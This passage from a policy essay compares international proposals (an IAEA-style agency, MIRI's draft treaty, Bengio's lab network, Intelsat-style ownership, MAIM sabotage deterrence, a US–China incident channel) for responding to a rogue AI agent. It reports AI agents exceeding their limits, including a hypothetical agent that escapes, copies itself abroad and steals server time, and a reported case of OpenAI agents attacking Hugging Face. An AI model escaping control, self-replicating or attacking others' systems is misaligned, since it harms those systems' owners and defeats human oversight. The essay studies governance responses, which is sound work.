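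A government might also use the procedure against a rival. It could report a rival's ordinary software as a rogue agent, or plant copies of a real rogue agent on the rival's servers to give a foreign service access to them. Under the test-ban treaty, a state that makes an abusive request may have to pay the costs and may temporarily lose its right to request inspections or to sit on the Executive Council. These penalties would do little to deter a great power. A more effective approach would be to remove the reward for abuse by choosing an operator with no ties to the accuser and barring it from passing on anything it saw.

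Drafting cannot fully solve the problem of refusal. Suppose B declares the certification invalid and keeps the service out. The founders could reduce the damage by appointing the technical staff, the operator and the reviewers in advance, for long terms, so that B could not block them later as China and Russia blocked the Iran experts. But if the service forced its way into B's servers, B might treat that as an attack, whatever the Council had agreed beforehand.

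Other governments could still act on their own side of the border. After Russia ended UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024, the United States and its allies set up their own monitoring team. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reports that they may do the same for Iran. Similarly, the standing authority could require states to block traffic from any data centre where the technical body had not confirmed that the agent was gone. B's cloud companies would lose foreign customers while B refused, and it would be harder for the copies there to get out. The block would not need B's help, but it would work only if most countries connected to B took part.

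## Proposed AI bodies compared with the Council

A standing authority would leave the Security Council in charge. Most proposals for AI institutions would create a new body instead. They differ in who decides, what vote is required, who enforces the decision, and what happens if a leading power refuses to cooperate.

### An agency that reports to the Council

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most capable AI would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea the next month.

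The IAEA's inspectors report to a 35-state Board of Governors. A simple majority of the Board can find a state in breach of its obligations, and no member has a veto. But as Wasil and colleagues point out, the agency "does not have the authority to take action directly". It can only report the breach to the Security Council, and the outcomes have varied widely.

| State reported | Board's vote | What the Council did | What happened next |
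|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | 28 to 2, with 4 abstentions | Asked it to reconsider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty | A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production until 2002 |
| North Korea, 2003 | 31 to 0, with 2 abstentions | Adopted no resolution until 2006, and imposed sanctions after the first nuclear test | It tested five more bombs by 2017 |
| Iran, 2006 | 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions | Imposed sanctions from December 2006 | Iran accepted limits in 2015 |
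| Syria, 2011 | 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions | Nothing | Israel had already bombed the suspected reactor in 2007 |

The Security Council has acted late or been blocked in some of the cases where it could have done the most good. It imposed nuclear sanctions on North Korea only after the country had tested a nuclear weapon, and Russia and China vetoed several resolutions on Syria.

Iran is the best case for referral, though the process was slow. An exiled opposition group exposed the secret nuclear programme in 2002, and more than four years passed before the first UN sanctions, which helped bring Iran to the 2015 deal. The United States, a permanent member of the Council, left that deal in 2018 even though IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then cut back its compliance as American sanctions tightened.

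A finding by the IAEA can also serve as a pretext for force that the Security Council has not authorized. On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Without Council authorization, Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and American aircraft joined in nine days later.

An AI agency built on this model would supply the independent evidence that the Council lacks. In the hypothetical case, its board could find by majority vote that the agent had escaped from a company in country A. But enforcement would still go to the Council, where A could veto it.

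*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a way to enforce AI standards without a Council vote. An international body would certify countries whose regulators met common standards, and its members would refuse to trade AI products and chips with uncertified countries. This could put strong pressure on a small country, but few governments could afford to stop trading with the United States or China.

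### MIRI's two-member council

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published the most detailed legal text, a draft treaty in fifteen articles by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until people know how to build it safely. They think this could take decades.

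The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit that some 2025 models had already exceeded. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval. Anyone who owned chips equivalent to more than sixteen H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, would have to keep them in monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would govern the treaty. It could act only if both agreed, and each could veto any decision by the technical body that tracks chips and sets the limits. The head of that body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both members approved it. Inspectors from both countries would have to be present and agree in writing before a monitored training run began.

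Other states could join the treaty but would have no vote. The Executive Council could amend the treaty on their behalf, which the five permanent members cannot do with the UN Charter. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as reflecting which states hold power, and they expect the Executive Council to admit other important states.

Two voters should agree more often than five. In the earlier voting model, two members acting in good faith would pass 81% of justified actions and 4% of unjustified ones. If one member had an interest to protect, they would pass only 9% of justified actions. This problem would especially affect inspections, because inspecting a suspected site requires both members' consent, so each could refuse an inspection of its own territory. Partly for this reason, both would also use their spies and satellites to check on each other, and the technical body would have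 to give them everything it learned.

The clauses on "protective actions" differ most from the Security Council. A member state with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence could act alone, without a vote. It could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres, whether or not the target had joined the treaty. It would normally have to try milder measures first, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, but could skip them in an emergency. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards.

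That review is weak because the Executive Council acts by consensus, so if the United States bombed the wrong building, it would have to agree to any finding against itself. The legal basis is also doubtful for states that never joined, because a treaty cannot take away their rights. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 and argue that superintelligence may justify using it pre-emptively, but this goes well beyond the *Caroline* standard.

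A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice and give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable, and it remains open to attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues admit that this would be hard to enforce, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building bombs despite UN sanctions. They suggest the option of having American and Chinese officials install switches in each other's clusters that could disable them permanently.

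A crisis over another issue, such as Taiwan, could also disrupt an AI council of two. This happened to nuclear arms control between the United States and Russia. Under the START treaties, the two countries inspected each other's nuclear forces and settled disputes in a joint commission that decided by consensus. According to Wasil and colleagues, this worked for START I. But Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its part in the successor treaty, New START, in 2023, mainly because of Western support for Ukraine. New START expired in February 2026.

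The draft would do little about the agent in the invented case, because it allows protective actions only to stop superintelligence, and a program that steals server time is far less capable than that. Scher and colleagues wrote it for a world where no one has yet trained the most dangerous systems. They warn that once a system can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments will also have to control its use, which would be much more intrusive.

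### Bengio's network of laboratories

Yoshua Bengio's proposal is the closest to Drexler's well-prepared world. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Bengio called for a network of non-profit laboratories in different countries, under multilateral oversight, to work on safe AI and prepare defences against rogue systems. If one laboratory failed or came under hostile control, the others could respond. Shared oversight would make it harder for any government to turn the work into a weapon. The laboratories would keep some of their methods secret so that a rogue AI could not prepare for them.

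More laboratories also mean more places from which a dangerous system could escape. Suppose each laboratory has a 2% chance of an escape in a given year, and each laboratory's defences fail 30% of the time.

| Laboratories | Chance of at least one escape in a year | Chance that every defence fails | Chance of an escape that nobody stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Five | 9.6% | 0.24% | 0.02% |

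In this invented example, the network is much safer than a single laboratory, but only because the defences fail independently. If all five laboratories shared the same methods, and so the same blind spots, the chance of an escape that nobody stopped would be close to 3%, almost five times as high as with one laboratory. The network would therefore need some real variety in its methods, even though shared methods would be cheaper.

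Scher and colleagues doubt that any such defence would be enough. They expect AI to make some kinds of attack, possibly including biological ones, cheap and very hard to stop. Even where defence eventually wins, they think there will be a dangerous period before people have protected everything that matters. Bengio's network could shorten that period if it started early, but could hardly eliminate it.

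The proposal is mostly about research, and it leaves open who could order the use of a defence on another country's machines. The network would lose only one or two laboratories if a leading power refused to take part, but the laboratories could not override that power's refusal to let the network's AI services into its data centres. In the invented case, the network could replace the company in E as a more trustworthy operator, but it would need the same permission as the company.

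### Shared ownership

Two proposals would give other countries a share in the AI project itself. Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, examined one precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

Intelsat was an international organization that owned and ran communications satellites. It began in August 1964 with a small group of mostly Western states, and put its first satellite into orbit the following April. Members had votes in proportion to their investment, and the American member, a company called Comsat, started with 61%. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's vote at 40%.

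Under those agreements, an important decision on Intelsat's board needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their votes. A member with 40% of the votes could block a weighted vote, because the others had only 60% between them, but a nearly united board could still overrule it. The Security Council has no such check on a permanent member. The American share later fell to about a quarter as other countries used the satellites more, and the United States could no longer block a weighted vote alone. An AI body that tied votes to use would adapt to such changes better than the Council, whose permanent seats were assigned in 1945.

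Hadshar and MacAskill find it somewhat encouraging that the United States agreed to share control of an important technology while it was far ahead. It also helped that the founders started quickly on interim terms and left the hardest bargaining until later.

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival organization, Intersputnik, in 1971. This did little harm, since two satellite networks can operate side by side. But two rival AGI projects would race each other, and China would be unlikely to join a project in which the United States held most of the votes. Intelsat also enforced very little. Its members agreed to consult it before setting up competing satellite systems, but it could not stop them.

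Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that ordinary private companies develop AGI, with shares open to investors and governments worldwide, under stronger corporate governance and rules set by the host country. Foreigners would then gain from the companies' success and have less reason to fear them or race against them. Bostrom's main argument is that this is practical, because companies, shares and property law already exist.

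Shareholders would vote in proportion to their shares, so a country with no money to invest would have no vote. Foreign investors in a Chinese or American developer would also depend on the host government to respect their property rights, and both governments already restrict foreign investment in sensitive technology. In a crisis, the host government could take over the company.

Neither form of ownership would authorize anyone to enter a foreign server. In the hypothetical case, a government that owned a tenth of the developer might get an early warning and could press the board to shut the agent down, if the company were still able to do so. Ownership seems more useful for reducing the motive for a race than for dealing with an escaped agent.

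### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale, describes a system of deterrence with no authorizing body. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than risk its survival by letting the rival gain sole control of superintelligence. The great power might begin with spying and covert damage to a training run, move on to open cyberattacks and, if these failed, bomb the data centres. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD), and think it already more or less exists.

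Under this proposal, each state would decide for itself when to act and enforce the decision with its own spies, hackers and armed forces. A leading power that ignored the warnings would face sabotage, so this is the only one of these proposals that directly addresses a refusal by the United States or China. The Security Council veto was designed to avoid this kind of forcible action against a major power.

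The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that sabotage would reliably stop a determined state, and worried that planning for it would make war more likely. Nuclear deterrence only requires a state to survive an attack and hit back, whereas a saboteur has to find a rival's AI project in time and do enough damage to stop it, while the rival hides and spreads out its computers.

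David Abecassis of MIRI, one of the people behind the draft treaty, raised a different problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Threats deter only if both sides know what would trigger them. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about the point when AI starts to improve itself rapidly, but Abecassis thought that point would be hard to see from outside and might come too late. He preferred earlier limits that a rival could observe. The draft treaty's cap on training is one such limit.

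His objection became stronger in 2026, when OpenAI took several days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A foreign intelligence service might know less than OpenAI did, and could mistake an accident for a bid for dominance.

Deterrence also works only on someone who can be frightened. A threat to bomb data centres might make A's government supervise its developers more closely. It would not affect an agent that nobody controls, and bombing A's data centres would leave its copies in the other countries running.

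### The Manhattan Trap

All the proposals so far assume that states will be tempted to cheat. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the temptation may be weaker than it looks, because the belief that would lead a government to race to superintelligence also gives it reasons to fear the race. A government would race only if it believed that the technology could give it overwhelming power. But if it believes that, it should also expect its rivals to attack before it succeeds. It should also worry about losing control of the system, and about what the people in charge of it could do to its own democracy.

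Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence poses a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Reassurance then matters more than punishment. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, so an agreement needs punishment to hold.

An invented example shows when this is true. Suppose two powers can each race or hold back, and mutual restraint is worth 10 to each. Winning the race safely is worth 15, losing it to a rival costs 10, and a disaster costs everyone 20. If both race, each wins half the time. If r is the chance that any race ends in disaster, racing alone is worth:

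15 × (1 − r) − 20 × r = 15 − 35r

This is less than 10 when r is above one-seventh, or about 14%. The table shows how sure a power must be that its rival will hold back before holding back becomes its own better choice.

| Chance that a race ends in disaster | Value of racing alone | Confidence needed in the rival's restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.5 | None is enough |
| 20% | 8 | 83% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 61% |
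| 50% | −2.5 | 33% |

A treaty could thus do without most enforcement if both governments thought a race was dangerous enough. It would still need good verification, so inspectors and chip counts would help it more than sanctions. A government that put the risk at 20% would have to be fairly sure that the other was not cheating.

The weakness is that each government acts on its own estimate of the danger. If one government puts r at 10%, it will race, and the other then does better to race too. Companies and smaller states also make their own estimates. Leaders do not yet seem very frightened. In September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

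### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The agreements between the two leading powers are much more modest than any of these designs. China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Later that month, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

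The US and China describe their dialogue slightly differently. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) refers to a dialogue on artificial intelligence, with the next round in November. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises.

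Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. By 17 November the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better model for these details than the 1963 hotline. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war. The country whose weapon it was also had to try to make it harmless. An AI version could require a warning within an hour of discovering that a system was copying itself outside its developer's control, and an immediate attempt to shut it down.

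A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Beforehand, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control. The account mentions neither the channel nor another round of the dialogue.

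The next day Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention this either, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither government had explained how the agreement would work. In the same week, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

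The channel is still worth having. It resembles an early step in MIRI's plan, which starts with hotlines and declarations and adds binding limits only later. In the invented case, A could tell B within the first hour that the agent was an accident, not an attack, which might prevent the worst misunderstanding. But nothing yet obliges A to give this warning, and the channel doesn't include C, D and E.

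### What each proposal gives up

Each of these arrangements avoids some of the Council's failures by accepting another.

| Proposal | What it keeps from the Council | What it drops | Failure it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agency on the IAEA model | The Council's vote on enforcement, including the veto | Reliance on governments' own evidence | A permanent member can ignore a proven breach |
| MIRI's agreement | A veto for each leading power | Elected members, and a vote before the use of force | One state may attack by mistake, and the United States and China can block any finding against themselves |
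| Bengio's network | Oversight by several governments | Power to bind states or authorize force | Good defences may exist that nobody has permission to use abroad |
| Intelsat-style organization | Extra weight for the leading power | Permanent privileges and an absolute veto | A rival power stays out and builds its own system |
| Open global investment | Very little | Decisions by states as equals or as great powers | The host government can overrule the shareholders |
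| Threatened sabotage | The great powers' ability to stop one another | Any common decision | A misread signal could start a war |
| Treaty that relies on fear of a race | The need for the leading powers to agree | Most enforcement | It collapses if one government thinks racing is safe |
| US–China channel | Contact between two permanent members in a crisis | Votes, binding duties and all other states | A warning may never come, or may lead to nothing |
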